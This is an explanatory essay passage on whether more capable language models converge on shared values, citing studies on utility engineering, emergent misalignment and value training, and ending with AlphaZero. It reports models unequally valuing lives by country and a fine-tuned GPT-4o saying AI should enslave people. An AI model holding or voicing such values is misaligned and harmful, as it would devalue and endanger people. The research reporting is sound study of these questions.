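Language models vary in ability much more than people do, so we can test whether the more capable ones have more similar values. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and worked out which values best fit the choices. The more capable models chose more consistently, and their values were more alike. But people wouldn't approve of all the values they shared. Some models valued lives in certain countries well above lives in others. The models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so some of these rankings may reflect how the researchers asked the question.

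Other experiments suggest that training can change a model's values without a matching change in its abilities. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave alarming answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave people, while the original model almost never did. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had more encouraging results with older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it did better on the test but not in separate audits.

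The audits suggest that such changes don't always carry over to new situations. This evidence fits the view that a model's abilities don't determine its values, though these experiments changed the values of existing models only within a limited range.

The agreement between capable models is weak evidence about intelligence in general, because the models didn't arrive at their values independently. They learned from much the same human writing, which Mazeika and colleagues thought was the likely reason their values were similar. Developers then train them to give answers that people approve of. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, goes further and argues that today's models don't reason morally at all, because they reflect their designers' ethics and don't work out which principles they should follow. Even if Lu underrates the models, their values still weren't formed independently.

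A proper test of the orthogonality thesis would require very capable agents that had not learned from people. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, comes closest. It learned Go only by playing against itself and became far better than any human player. It never acquired a goal other than winning, but its training taught it nothing about the world beyond the board.
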